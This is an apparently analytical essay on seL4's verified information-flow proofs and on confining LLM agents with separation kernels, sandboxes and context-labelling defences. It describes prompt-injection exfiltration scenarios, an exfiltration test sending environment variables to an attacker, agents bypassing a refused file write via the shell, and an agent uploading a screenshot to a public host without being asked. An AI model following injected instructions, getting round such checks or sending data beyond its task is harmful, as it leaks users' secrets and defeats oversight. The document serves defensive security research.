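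### What the configuration must exclude

seL4's C code stayed the same apart from the new scheduler and one minor change to make verification easier. But the proof revealed several kernel features that would carry information between partitions, so Murray and colleagues restricted how the initial thread may set up the system.

**Synchronous messages.** seL4 also has synchronous endpoints, where a sender waits until a receiver is ready. The sender learns something about the receiver from the wait, so information flows both ways. The rules for deriving the flow policy therefore treat such an endpoint as a two-way connection. Partitions with a one-way connection have to use asynchronous endpoints or shared memory.

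**Interrupts.** A device normally raises an interrupt when it needs attention. seL4's mechanism for passing interrupts to programs does not keep different partitions' interrupts separate. Murray and colleagues forbade use of the mechanism rather than rewriting it. Only the timer interrupt stays on, and only the kernel handles it. Device drivers therefore have to keep checking their devices, which is common practice on separation kernels.

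Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. The hardware that confines programs to their own memory does not check these accesses, so a device could overwrite another partition or the kernel. Rushby's example kernel excluded DMA for this reason. Newer computers often have a separate unit, called an IOMMU, that restricts which memory devices can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes it into account.

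Deleting a capability can leak information between partitions, which surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when someone deletes the last capability to it. If partition 1 deletes its capability to partition 2's endpoint, what the kernel does next depends on whether partition 2 still has a capability to the same endpoint, and partition 1 could observe the difference. To prevent this, the initial thread puts a copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary in a place no partition can access, so a partition's own copy is never the last one. This makes the channels between partitions permanent.

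### What the proof assumes

Murray and colleagues name three ways a published security proof can fail. The logic can be wrong, the assumptions can be unrealistic, or the property can mean less than people thought. Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the logic, so an error there is unlikely. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current assumptions and advises readers who are worried about the proof to focus on them.

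| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The initial thread set up the intended policy | The theorem starts from the state that this thread leaves behind |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, is correct | The proof begins once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state |
| The assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct | This code enters and leaves the kernel and operates the hardware directly, below the level of C |
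| The hardware works as its formal model predicts | A proof can only be about the model, and faults or tampering can make a real chip behave differently |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The model leaves these mechanisms out and treats them as having no effect on the kernel's behaviour |
| DMA devices are absent or behave properly | The model lets only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory |
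| The compiler and linker are correct, unless a tool has verified the binary | The main proof ends at the C code |

On processors for which the project has binary verification, the proof does not need to assume that the compiler is correct. A separate set of automatic tools proves that the compiled machine code matches the behavior of the C code as modeled in the proof, so a compiler bug would show up as a failed check.

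The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass. The seL4 Foundation says this is false. The theorem remains valid, but only for the channels in the model. Murray and colleagues gave an example in 2013. If someone ported seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching partitions, the registers would leak data, and the proof might still succeed because the model did not include them.

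The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a similar fault in how the kernel handled one Arm register when it switched between threads. In some circumstances, the fault let one thread overwrite a value that another was about to read. A more serious fault in cache maintenance could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm systems. Both faults affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that context switching and cache maintenance work correctly. The next major release followed an audit of the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the AI company Anthropic reported some of the issues fixed in that release.

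By contrast, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof was finished. The Foundation promotes seL4, so it has an interest in that claim, but it also published the two faults above and rated the crash as critical. This record and those faults suggest that someone assessing a system built on seL4 should spend most of the time on the proofs' assumptions.

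### Other verified kernels

seL4 is one of many separation kernels. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017), in *High-Assurance Separation Kernels*, compared twenty of them and found none with a published size above 10,000 lines. The proofs about these kernels differ mainly in how close they come to the code that runs.

INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time system, has a machine-checked information-flow proof for a detailed, hand-written model. Murray and colleagues point out that only a careful informal argument links the model to the code. A programming mistake could therefore break the isolation without affecting the proof, and someone has to update the model whenever the code changes.

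For PikeOS, another commercial kernel, one proof establishes a form of intransitive noninterference for a model of the kernel's interface. Separate work verified parts of the C source, but for narrower properties such as memory separation.

The proof for PROSPER, a small academic kernel for Arm processors, goes down to machine code. It compares the real system with an ideal one in which the partitions run on separate machines and exchange messages, which is very close to Rushby's original aim. PROSPER can be verified at that level partly because it does so little, with nothing like seL4's dynamic memory allocation or its transfer of capabilities within a partition.

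### The state of the proofs in 2026

A proof about seL4 applies to a particular type of processor and configuration. The 2013 theorem was for 32-bit Arm. The newer 64-bit Arm version (AArch64) had no confidentiality proof until 2026, when Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, completed one (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*).

The extension had to cover virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic, which the verified 64-bit configuration supports and which were new to the security proofs. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft writes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that the team had to develop new proof techniques to account for data left in physical registers. Most kernel objects stay in memory, but the kernel loads the state of a virtual processor or a floating-point unit into these registers, and the contents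 can stay there after the kernel has switched to another thread.

Coverage now looks like this:

| Processor | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes, since 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no |

The last row matters because x86 processors run most desktop computers and servers. On x86, seL4 has a proof that its code does what the specification describes, but no proof that it prevents information leaks. The security proofs in the 32-bit Arm row apply to a configuration without support for virtual machines.

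The seL4 Foundation lists binary verification for 32-bit Arm. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced it for RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture to have it. The Foundation lists none for 64-bit Arm, so the compiler remains part of the trusted computing base on that architecture.

All of these proofs are for a single processor core. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that researchers are working on a multicore design in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. Another version of seL4 has finer control over processor time and is meant for systems such as cars that mix critical and less critical tasks. It was proved functionally correct on RISC-V in 2026, but the security proofs do not yet cover it.

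Developers used to write the partition schedule into a file that they compiled into the kernel. Since the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026), initialisation code outside the kernel sets the schedule when the system starts. That code must now also get the schedule right before the partitions begin to run.

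## An agent inside a kernel partition

Murray and colleagues treat all code outside the kernel as malicious, so their threat model covers a hijacked agent. How much this helps the mail assistant depends on which of its parts share a partition.

### A hijacked model as one more hostile program

When a prompt injection succeeds, the model outputs different tool calls, and the agent program carries them out. These run as ordinary instructions and system calls from a thread that holds the same capabilities as before, so the injection breaks none of the proof's assumptions. The attacker can do at most what a malicious programmer could have done by writing the whole agent.

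Murray and colleagues assume that a program's behaviour depends only on the registers and memory it can read, but a language model usually picks each token partly at random. The assumption still holds if the random numbers come from a generator whose state is in the partition's own memory. A hardware random-number source would be an input that the proof's model doesn't include.

Injected text could also do damage before the theorem applies, by influencing an agent that helps configure the system. Developers have begun to use agents for this kind of work. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes a framework in which agents help write the models, contracts and code of systems built on seL4, with defined points for human review.

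In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks. They found 11 with equivalent protection and 65 with no counterpart. They attribute this to agent developers treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system assumes that any running program may be hostile. In their experiments on three coding agents, an agent could use the shell to make a file write that its file tool had refused, because the check was inside the tool. A kernel would refuse both attempts because it checks the capabilities of the thread that makes the call.

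### Everything in one partition

The simplest way to run the mail assistant on seL4 is to put all of it in one partition, perhaps inside a copy of Linux.

```
[ private files + mail + model + network card ]  <-->  outside world
```

The theorem covers only partitions, so whichever partition controls the network card has to represent the outside world. Anything that reaches that partition counts as having left the machine. Here the key is in that partition from the beginning, so it counts as having already left.

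In seL4's flow policy, every partition may send information to itself. Nonleakage therefore doesn't limit how the private files affect the network card, and the theft of the key is consistent with the proof. But if the same computer runs a payroll program in another partition with no channel to the assistant, the theorem still prevents the hijacked model from reading the payroll.

Most agent sandboxes enclose the whole agent and, as Li and colleagues point out, add no second level of privilege inside it. In *Sandlock*, a paper on a Linux sandbox for agents, Wang and Zheng (2026) argue that no single sandbox can separate private data, untrusted text and network access, because an agent often needs all three for one legitimate step.

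### No route from the files to the network

The next policy moves the network card and the private files into partitions of their own and lets information flow only inward.

```
network  -->  assistant  <--  private files
```

The network partition receives mail and copies it to a page that the assistant can read. The assistant, which includes the model, can also read the private files. The policy allows no information to flow back to the network.

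Only the scheduler and the network partition itself can now influence the network partition. By nonleakage, no packet it sends can depend on the key, whatever the stranger wrote and even if the LLM fully obeyed. This bound allows no flow at all, and it holds for every channel in the proof's model.

Forbidding flows to the network partition removes most of the assistant's usefulness. The assistant can read the budget messages and show the user a summary on a local screen, but it can't send the summary to the manager. It can't even ask the network partition to fetch an older message, because the request would itself be an outward flow.

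One could instead put the assistant and the mail on the network's side and leave the private files in a partition that nothing else can read. The assistant could then send the budget summary, which doesn't need the private folder, and the theorem would still protect the key. But the assistant could no longer send a contract from the folder to a lawyer. The theorem also wouldn't protect the user's mail, much of which is private, just as it didn't protect the key when everything shared one partition.

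### A route through a gateway

To let the assistant send things, the policy needs a way out, which the gateway provides from a partition of its own.

```
private files  -->  assistant  -->  gateway  -->  network
                        ^                            |
                        +----------------------------+
```

The theorem now guarantees that information from the files and the assistant reaches the network partition only through the gateway. A hijacked model can't open its own connection, write to the network card or create a new channel. A reviewer looking for leaks of the key can concentrate on the gateway and ignore the model, the agent program, its libraries and any copy of Linux underneath them, which together may run to millions of lines.

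The theorem still leaves it to the gateway to decide what gets through.

The location of the recipient list also matters, because a hijacked model can add the stranger to the list if it is in a file that the assistant can write. To prevent this, the gateway can keep the list in its own memory, while the assistant puts outgoing messages in a page of its own that the gateway may only read. seL4's integrity theorem then guarantees that the assistant can't change the list, provided that the user edits it by a route that doesn't pass through the assistant.

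The threat model trusts no code outside the kernel, so it doesn't trust the network partition either. If the gateway approves a message to the manager and hands it over as plain text, a compromised network driver could send that text anywhere. To prevent this, the gateway would have to encrypt the message for the mail server, much as the encryption unit did in Rushby's design, and the mail server would then have to deliver it correctly.

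Engineers already build systems with this structure on seL4 for other purposes. In the summit abstracts, Andrew Ruef of the Institute for Defense Analyses describes how a user can view and work with a display from another security domain in real time. A small broker is the only software with access to both domains.

Wang and Zheng offer something similar for agents on ordinary Linux. Sandlock can run a task as a pipeline of stages, each a separate group of processes with its own file and network permissions, connected by pipes. In their example, one stage reads a secret file and passes its text to another that converts it to capitals. An attacker who takes over the second stage can't open the secret file but already has the text that came through the pipe. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock limits what each stage can do, but not what the pipes carry. It also doesn't check that the division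 into stages makes sense, which they leave to whoever writes the pipeline.

### What fits badly

All three policies assume that the model runs inside the assistant's partition, on hardware the proof covers, for a task whose channels someone could foresee. Real deployments often violate at least one of these assumptions.

**Shared model servers.** Large models need so much memory that several agents often share one server. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, set up three agents in separate sandboxes that all send their queries to a single server, which holds models totalling 173 GB on one machine's graphics processors (GPUs). Expressed as a flow policy, the arrangement looks like this for any two of the agents:

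```
agent A  <-->  model server  <-->  agent B
```

Each agent has to send its context to the server and receive a reply, so the policy allows information to flow both ways between each agent and the server. It therefore also permits a flow from A to B through the server. Whether A's secrets actually reach B depends on the server's code, which is large and unverified.

The server also holds data that could leak. While it works on a context, it stores intermediate results in a key–value cache to avoid processing the same text again. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgenTEE* that someone who could read this cache might be able to reconstruct earlier instructions, and that someone who could alter it might steer the model without changing any visible text.

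Sharing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) would be less of a problem. Several partitions could have read-only access to the same weights without creating a storage channel between them, because none could change the weights. But each partition would need its own server program, its own cache and its own share of computing time.

**Accelerators.** Most large models run on GPUs or similar chips, which normally fetch data by direct memory access. The seL4 proofs do not cover untrusted devices that do this, so staying strictly within the theorem would mean running the model on a single processor core with no accelerator, which is practical only for small models. According to the summit abstracts, Gernot Heiser's group at UNSW Sydney is working on a clean model of IOMMU support, but that work is unfinished.

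An accelerator also has its own memory, so if two partitions take turns using it, one could leave data there for the other. The kernel proof does not cover clearing that memory between turns. Murray and colleagues assume that the initial configuration prevents partitions from communicating through external devices, so whoever sets up the system would have to make sure that something clears the memory.

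**Remote models.** Many agents send each query, with its full context, to a company that runs the model on its own machines. If the assistant reads the file with the key, the next query carries the key to the provider, even without an attack. The policy with no route out is impossible here because the assistant must query the provider at every step.

A partition that communicates only with the provider could serve as a second gateway. The provider would then join the trusted computing base, along with everything it does with other customers' contexts. The connection is also hard to restrict. Wang and Zheng note that a list of permitted network addresses is not enough, because an attacker's service may be reachable through the same address as the model. Checking each request's host name and path is more precise, but web traffic is encrypted, so the sandbox can do this only if the agent accepts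 a certificate that lets the sandbox read the traffic.

An agent's tasks change from day to day, such as sending a summary to a manager on Monday and a contract to a lawyer on Tuesday. Nobody knows in advance which files, tools and recipients the agent will need, and the model chooses many of them while it works. Wang and Zheng give the example of installing a software package and then testing it. The installation needs network access and the tests should not have it, but the agent does both within one task.

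seL4's flow policy can't follow such changes, because the channels between partitions are permanent. One could restart the system with a new policy for each task, but some trusted person or program would have to write the policy every time. The alternative is to fix a broad policy at the start and leave the decisions about each task to the gateway, which makes the gateway larger and harder to check.

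Sandlock is more flexible because it lets the program that launched a task withdraw permissions while the task runs. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney is developing Carrels, a platform on seL4 where small services in isolated containers can start, stop and move while the system runs. Zhu's summit abstract reports preliminary performance results but mentions no proof that information flow stays within a policy when the containers change.

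### Sandboxes on unverified kernels

In practice, developers confine agents with tools built on Linux or on hypervisors, and nobody has proved noninterference for these tools. They differ in how much of the kernel the agent shares with other programs.

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs the agent on the shared Linux kernel and restricts it from there. Every outgoing connection passes through a proxy, which checks the destination, port and calling program and refuses anything the policy doesn't list. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate an AI agent* (2026) explains that the policy also lists the paths the agent may read and those it may also write, and that the kernel denies access to all others through Landlock, a Linux security feature. Another feature, seccomp, filters system calls. Red Hat includes OpenShell in version 3.5 of its AI platform as a developer preview.

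gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent and the real one. It handles the agent's system calls itself, so the agent has less direct contact with the host's kernel. A micro-VM goes further and gives each workload its own kernel in a small virtual machine, which the processor's virtualisation hardware separates from the host. Kata Containers is a widely used version.

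In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's red team considers it mandatory to limit outgoing connections and to block writes to configuration files and to anything outside the agent's workspace. The team recommends but does not require a separate kernel, and places gVisor between a fully shared kernel and a full virtual machine. It prefers controls in the operating system to controls in the agent program, because the agent program cannot monitor a command once it is running in a separate process.

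An incident in the gVisor demonstration shows why strong isolation isn't enough to prevent leaks. Perot and Chen asked one of their agents for a screenshot of a website. The agent's chat window couldn't display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. No one had attacked the agent, and gVisor had not failed, because the configuration gave the agent access to the internet. The upload did no harm because the picture showed a public web page, but uploading a private document in the same way would have leaked it.

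### Red Hat's test of two layers

In July 2026, Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* reported a test of OpenShell and Kata micro-VMs. Eitan Geiger set up three copies of the same coding agent on one cluster, with the same software image and model server, so that only the protection differed. One ran in a micro-VM, one in OpenShell, and one in OpenShell inside a micro-VM. A separate program on the cluster played the attacker and recorded anything that reached it.

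In the exfiltration test's scenario, an agent reviews a code change containing hidden instructions to send out the agent's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. Geiger ran the data-sending command himself in each copy, without using a model. He therefore assumed, as in the seL4 threat model, that the injection had already succeeded. OpenShell's policy allowed connections only to the model server.

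The other test used CVE-2026-31431, a flaw present in Linux kernels since 2017. It lets an unprivileged program alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the program may only read. Containers that start from the same image on the same machine share these copies, so a change made in one can appear in another. Geiger tried to alter a harmless marker file, then started a new container on the same machine and checked whether the file had changed there.

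| Attack | Micro-VM only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets to the attacker's program | secrets leaked | blocked | blocked |
| Alter a file in another container | blocked | succeeded | blocked |

Only OpenShell stopped the exfiltration, since the micro-VM treated the connection as normal traffic and let it out. The kernel attack succeeded against OpenShell with all its protections switched on, and only the micro-VM stopped it. That attack violated integrity without moving any secret, but it could lead to leaks because OpenShell's proxy relies on the same kernel as the agent. Geiger notes that an attacker who can alter files in the kernel's memory might be able to corrupt the proxy.

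The results are predictable from the two designs, and Red Hat's *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, published a week earlier, had described the same division of labour. The test was also an easy one for the proxy, because the agent had only one permitted destination, a model server on the same cluster, and Geiger reports no attempt to send secrets through it. This setup is close to the policy with no route out. The mail assistant would also need access to a mail server, whose address is the same whether a message is for the manager or the stranger, so a proxy that checks only destinations would let both messages through.

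A verified kernel would help with the second row of the table but not the first. seL4's integrity theorem rules out a program changing memory it may only read, so a flaw like CVE-2026-31431 can't exist in the verified code unless one of the proof's assumptions is false. If the agent ran on Linux inside an seL4 partition, that copy of Linux could still have the flaw, but an attacker who exploited it would remain in the partition. The secrets in the first row left through an ordinary network connection, which seL4 would allow if the flow policy did.

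### Proposals for a minimal kernel under agents

Several groups have proposed agent operating systems with a small trusted core, and some cite seL4 as a model. Their designs have much in common with the gateway policy, but they have proved much less.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal mainly from the technology company Tencent, describes four layers. At the bottom, a "Ghost Kernel" only allocates isolated memory, schedules processor time and measures what software has started, so that others can check it. Agents run in capsules that have no general system calls for opening files or network connections. Before a capsule starts, the agent must submit a manifest listing what it needs for the task, and the system builds an interface with only those operations. A policy layer compares each request with the manifest, and a gateway carries out the approved ones.

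This would handle changing tasks better than a fixed flow policy, because each capsule gets its own manifest. But the policy layer now makes the important decisions, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is more complex than the kernel. They also describe how a chain of permitted operations can leak data: an agent reads a document, has a model summarise it, and uploads the summary. To catch this, the policy layer would have to label data and track it through the whole chain. Even then, an agent could encode a secret in its choice between acceptable wordings.

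*AgenticOS* is a conceptual architecture. Its security analysis assumes that the Ghost Kernel is small enough to verify or audit closely, and mentions errors in memory management or in the control of direct memory access as remaining risks. The design requires proofs about the kernel, the main parts of the policy layer and the tool that builds the interfaces, but nobody has yet produced them, and a complete proof from manifest to behaviour is even further off.

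*Right to History* (2026) presents PunkGo, a kernel that checks agents' actions against the limits on what they may do and keeps a tamper-evident log. The design trusts the kernel but not the agent. PunkGo is written in Rust, which rules out many memory errors, but the paper leaves machine-checked verification to future work. Until that is done, we can only assume that PunkGo's code is correct, as was the case for seL4 before its proofs.

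The trusted computing base in *AgentKernel* (2026) is large and includes two language-model classifiers, one that filters the content reaching the agent and one that judges the agent's actions. Both are open to the kind of error that makes prompt injection possible, and the paper makes reducing the system's dependence on them a priority. The system's guarantees also require that three adapters be the only paths from an agent to models, tools and storage. An agent with leftover credentials or direct access to files could bypass them. A separation kernel could help here, since the seL4 theorem proves that no undeclared path exists among the channels it models.

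*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) discusses NanoBot, an agent whose core does little more than run the model and its tool calls, with most other functions moved into tools. The paper points out that this improves security only if the tools have less privilege than the core and something controls how they interact with it. Security does not improve if every tool keeps the user's full authority.

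Some machine-checked proofs cover agents, but at the layer above the kernel. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) uses Isabelle/HOL, the same proof checker as the seL4 project, to prove results about models of agents under prompt injection. The agent follows a plan fixed before it reads any untrusted text, and a monitor allows or denies each tool call. The proofs assume that the plan and the monitor are trustworthy, and they don't cover side channels. Dongol also verifies C programs split between a hardware-protected enclave and an untrusted host, where the attacker controls everything outside the enclave. That work assumes the enclave is isolated, whereas the seL4 project proves isolation between partitions. To combine the two kinds of result for a real agent, someone would still have to show that the running program matches the model and that the kernel's partitions provide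 the isolation the model assumes.

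## Whether one model context can be partitioned

All of these arrangements left the model's context undivided. Dividing it would be more useful. If one part could hold the stranger's message and another the key, with no information flowing between them, the assistant could read both without the message affecting what happened to the key.

### Attention and the token stream

seL4 relies on hardware to keep partitions apart. The kernel tells the processor which pages of memory each partition may use, and the processor refuses every other access, whatever the program is trying to do.

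Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that has no comparable check. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each token's list a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. The network calculates the weights from the text, and in the standard design every earlier token gets a weight above zero. The last token's list determines the probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a change to one output token can affect all later ones. Any input token may therefore influence any output token. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *GIF* and consider noninterference too strong a target for LLM agents.

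A programmer could force some of the attention weights to zero. If no later token could attend to the stranger's message, its content would have no effect on the output, but the assistant couldn't summarise the message either, so there would be no reason to include it. If the programmer stopped only the tool calls from attending to the message, its content could still affect them through the summary, because they could attend to that.

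Instructions and data are no easier to separate. Data execution prevention lets a processor mark a page of memory as data and block its contents from running as code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares defences against prompt injection to this mechanism and concludes that the defences are not a robust boundary. The markers that open a user's turn or a tool's result are ordinary tokens, and the model has only learned to treat the text after them differently.

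### Label creep

Any part of the context may have affected the output, so the output has to carry the join of all the labels in the context, as in the design by Costa and colleagues. The model's choice of tool and every argument of the call carry this same label, which also includes the labels of the tool descriptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through LLMs an open problem and accepts this rule as the only safe assumption for now.

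The problem is that the label only gets more restrictive as the context grows. Each label has a list of permitted readers and a mark for trust. The mail assistant's tools for opening files, searching the mailbox and sending mail all require a trusted context, because a stranger should not choose the file, the search or the recipient. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the budget figures to the manager, remind the lawyer about a contract and answer anything urgent in today's mail, and the model collects everything it needs before it sends anything.

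| Step | What enters the context | Who may read the result | Trusted? | Tool calls still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the user's request | anyone | yes | all |
| 2 | the budget file, which the manager may read | user, manager | yes | reading files and mail; writing to the manager |
| 3 | the contract, which the lawyer may read | user | yes | reading files and mail |
| 4 | today's mail, including a stranger's suggestion of lunch | user | no | none |

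Nobody has attacked the assistant, and the message to the manager would have contained only figures that the manager may see. But the program has to block the call because it can't show that the contract and the lunch invitation had no effect on the wording. The same message would have gone out if the model had written to the manager right after step 2, but a developer can't count on that because the model chooses the order of the steps.

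This is label creep, which researchers knew from ordinary programs long before LLMs. One remedy is to ask the user to approve each blocked call, but *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who get constant requests start approving them without thinking or give up on the system.

### Dropping text and running the model again

Most of a context usually has little to do with the next output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) use this in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* to find a less restrictive label. Their method has four steps:

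1. Run the model on the full context C and record its output y.
2. Pick a less restrictive label L′ and form a smaller context, C′, containing only the documents whose labels may flow to L′.
3. Calculate how likely the model would have been to produce y from C′. If y is almost as likely as before, accept L′ and try still less restrictive labels.
4. Run the model again on the smaller context for the label finally chosen. Return only the new output, with that label.

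"Almost as likely" has an exact meaning here. The perplexity of an output is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to its tokens, so a low perplexity means that the model finds the text unsurprising. The method accepts L′ if

perplexity of y given C′ − perplexity of y given C ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets.

Suppose the mail assistant reads three trusted messages from colleagues about the budget and an untrusted lunch invitation from a stranger. The model's summary of the budget is about as likely without the invitation, so the program runs the model again on only the trusted messages, and the assistant may send the new summary. Now suppose the stranger's message contains an injection, and the model responds with a call to open the file with the key. That call would be very unlikely without the stranger's message, so its label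 stays untrusted and the program blocks it. The key is safe, but the user doesn't get a summary. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can degrade the service this way.

The likelihood test only estimates influence, and an attacker may be able to mislead it. The last step guarantees secrecy even when the estimate is wrong, because the new output can't depend on the content of a document that was not in the context when the model produced it. A wrong estimate can only make the output less useful. The proof covers the program around the model and assumes that the documents are labelled correctly, but it assumes nothing about the model's behaviour.

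It also leaves a small gap, because the program chooses the label after reading the full context. Text excluded from the final run can therefore still affect whether the assistant is allowed to act. With two labels, someone who can observe only whether a message arrives learns at most one bit per query, but strict noninterference would forbid even that.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a model family from 2023. In the hardest test, each context held 14 documents with 14 different labels, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible subsets. The questions were about invented people's identity numbers and birth dates, and often more than one subset contained the answer. The method found exactly the right subsets for 86% of the questions. Prompting the model to list the documents it had used worked for 2% of the questions with the smaller Llama model and 13% with the larger one.

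The method was less successful on news articles, where a less restrictive label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions. It found that label for 57% of the 647 with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label with the smaller model, it had dropped a needed document, so the new answer could be worse than the old one. In 20 short agent conversations where the label could be improved, the method improved it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

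The number of extra queries the search needs may grow exponentially with the number of documents if they all have different labels. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", there is just one smaller context to try. If the developer knows in advance which label the output needs, the program can skip the search and leave out everything above that label from the start.

### Choosing the relevant text first

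RTBAS also relies on removing text, but it decides which text is relevant before the agent's final output. A component called a screener picks out the regions of the context that seem relevant to the next step. The program joins the labels of those regions and redacts everything whose label is not allowed to flow to the joined label. The model then works from the redacted context. If the tool call it requests would violate the policy, the program asks the user.

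Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that receives the context with its regions marked and predicts which are relevant. The other runs a small open model on the context together with a preliminary output from the agent. A classifier then uses statistics on the small model's attention weights to predict which regions the output depended on. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data.

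Both screeners make learned judgements. As in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, the guarantee comes from removing text, and a screener's error leads to an unnecessary question or missing information. An injection could also influence the screener, but if it made the screener select the stranger's message, the context would become untrusted and the program would stop to ask before any consequential call.

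Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. Across 629 combinations of task and attack, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. The policy did not cover one test case, in which a possible injection was in text written by the user, which was labeled as trusted. Compared with an undefended agent, task completion under attack fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively.

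Success varied widely between kinds of task, which the average doesn't show. On the Slack tasks, where the agent often had to read a web page and act on its contents, the success rate without attacks fell to 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener. The agent needed the untrusted text for these tasks, so no choice of regions could have made the context trusted. The benchmark refused the blocked calls, whereas a real user could have approved some.

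A second test covered accidental leaks in 37 hand-written cases involving shopping, payments and flights. A system that always asked for approval asked unnecessarily in 11 cases. RTBAS reduced this to 3 with the language-model screener and 6 with the attention screener. With each screener, there were 4 cases where RTBAS silently hid private data that the task legitimately needed. RTBAS also roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks.

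### Measuring influence inside the model

*GIF* ("geometric information flow") keeps the whole context and tries to measure how much each part of it affects the output. Štorek and colleagues take a span of text, such as one sentence of a stranger's message, and add small random changes, U, to its embeddings. They then use the mutual information I(U; Y) to measure how much the next token, Y, reveals about those changes. It is zero if Y is independent of U.

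Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so they replace the model with a simpler linear one that behaves the same way for very small changes. The score for a span is

½ log det(I + τM)

where I is the identity matrix, τ sets the size of the random changes and the matrix M describes how strongly a change in each direction shifts the probabilities of the next token. Their theorem is that I(U; Y) is at most this score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The proof checker Lean verified it, under the assumption that the model behaves smoothly near the given text.

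This proof is valid, but it establishes something much weaker than a limit on leakage. It covers only tiny changes to the embeddings around one fixed prompt, and replacing one word with another changes them by much more. For example, suppose the model must answer "yes" if the last digit of the key is 7 and "no" otherwise. If the digit is 3, the model confidently answers "no", and slightly changing the embedding of the 3 hardly affects the probabilities. The score is then close to zero, yet a stranger who reads the answer learns that the digit isn't 7.

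For the same reason, the bits that *GIF* reports cannot be subtracted from the 128 bits of the key. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an injected instruction. *GIF* scores its effect on the agent's recommendation at 82 bits, and the effect of the employer's own criteria at 27. These scores help identify what caused the recommendation, but they aren't an upper limit on how much someone could work out from it.

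In practice, the program uses random samples to estimate a version of the score that takes less computation, then ranks tokens by it. Štorek and colleagues tested the rankings on runs by six open models. The table gives the average chance that a run with a violation ranks above a harmless one, where 0.5 is what random ranking would give. The ranges cover results for different numbers of top-ranked tokens, from 5 to 50. The comparison is with the team's own version of the RTBAS attention method.

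| Benchmark | Type of violation | *GIF* | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | prompt injection | 0.75–0.91 | 0.56–0.84 |
| MSB | prompt injection | 0.84–0.92 | 0.53–0.76 |
| AgentDAM | leak of private data | 0.64–0.75 | 0.54–0.57 |

*GIF* is clearly better than attention, but both do worst on private data, the case closest to exfiltration. The test also used the benchmarks' records of which tokens were injected or private, and a deployed system wouldn't have those records.

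Štorek and colleagues show the highest-ranked spans to a language model, which decides whether to allow the call. Given these spans, a model with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-5.5 on the two injection benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost. The scores can come from a much smaller model than the agent's, with almost no loss of accuracy. That makes the method practical for commercial models whose internals are secret, but the theorem then applies to the scoring model and not to the agent's. In either case, the final decision is a learned judgement and the private text is still in the context, so a mistake can leak it.

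### Reconstructing flows afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that searches the log of a finished run for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tool calls, without looking inside the model. It keeps a graph of where each piece of text came from, including text that the agent stored in one session and retrieved days later.

When the log shows a sensitive call, NeuroTaint first compares the call's arguments with the source text, looking for exact copies, shared fragments and sentences with similar meaning. A stranger's text can also change which tool the agent uses without any of the text's words appearing in the call. So if the comparison finds nothing, NeuroTaint uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral.

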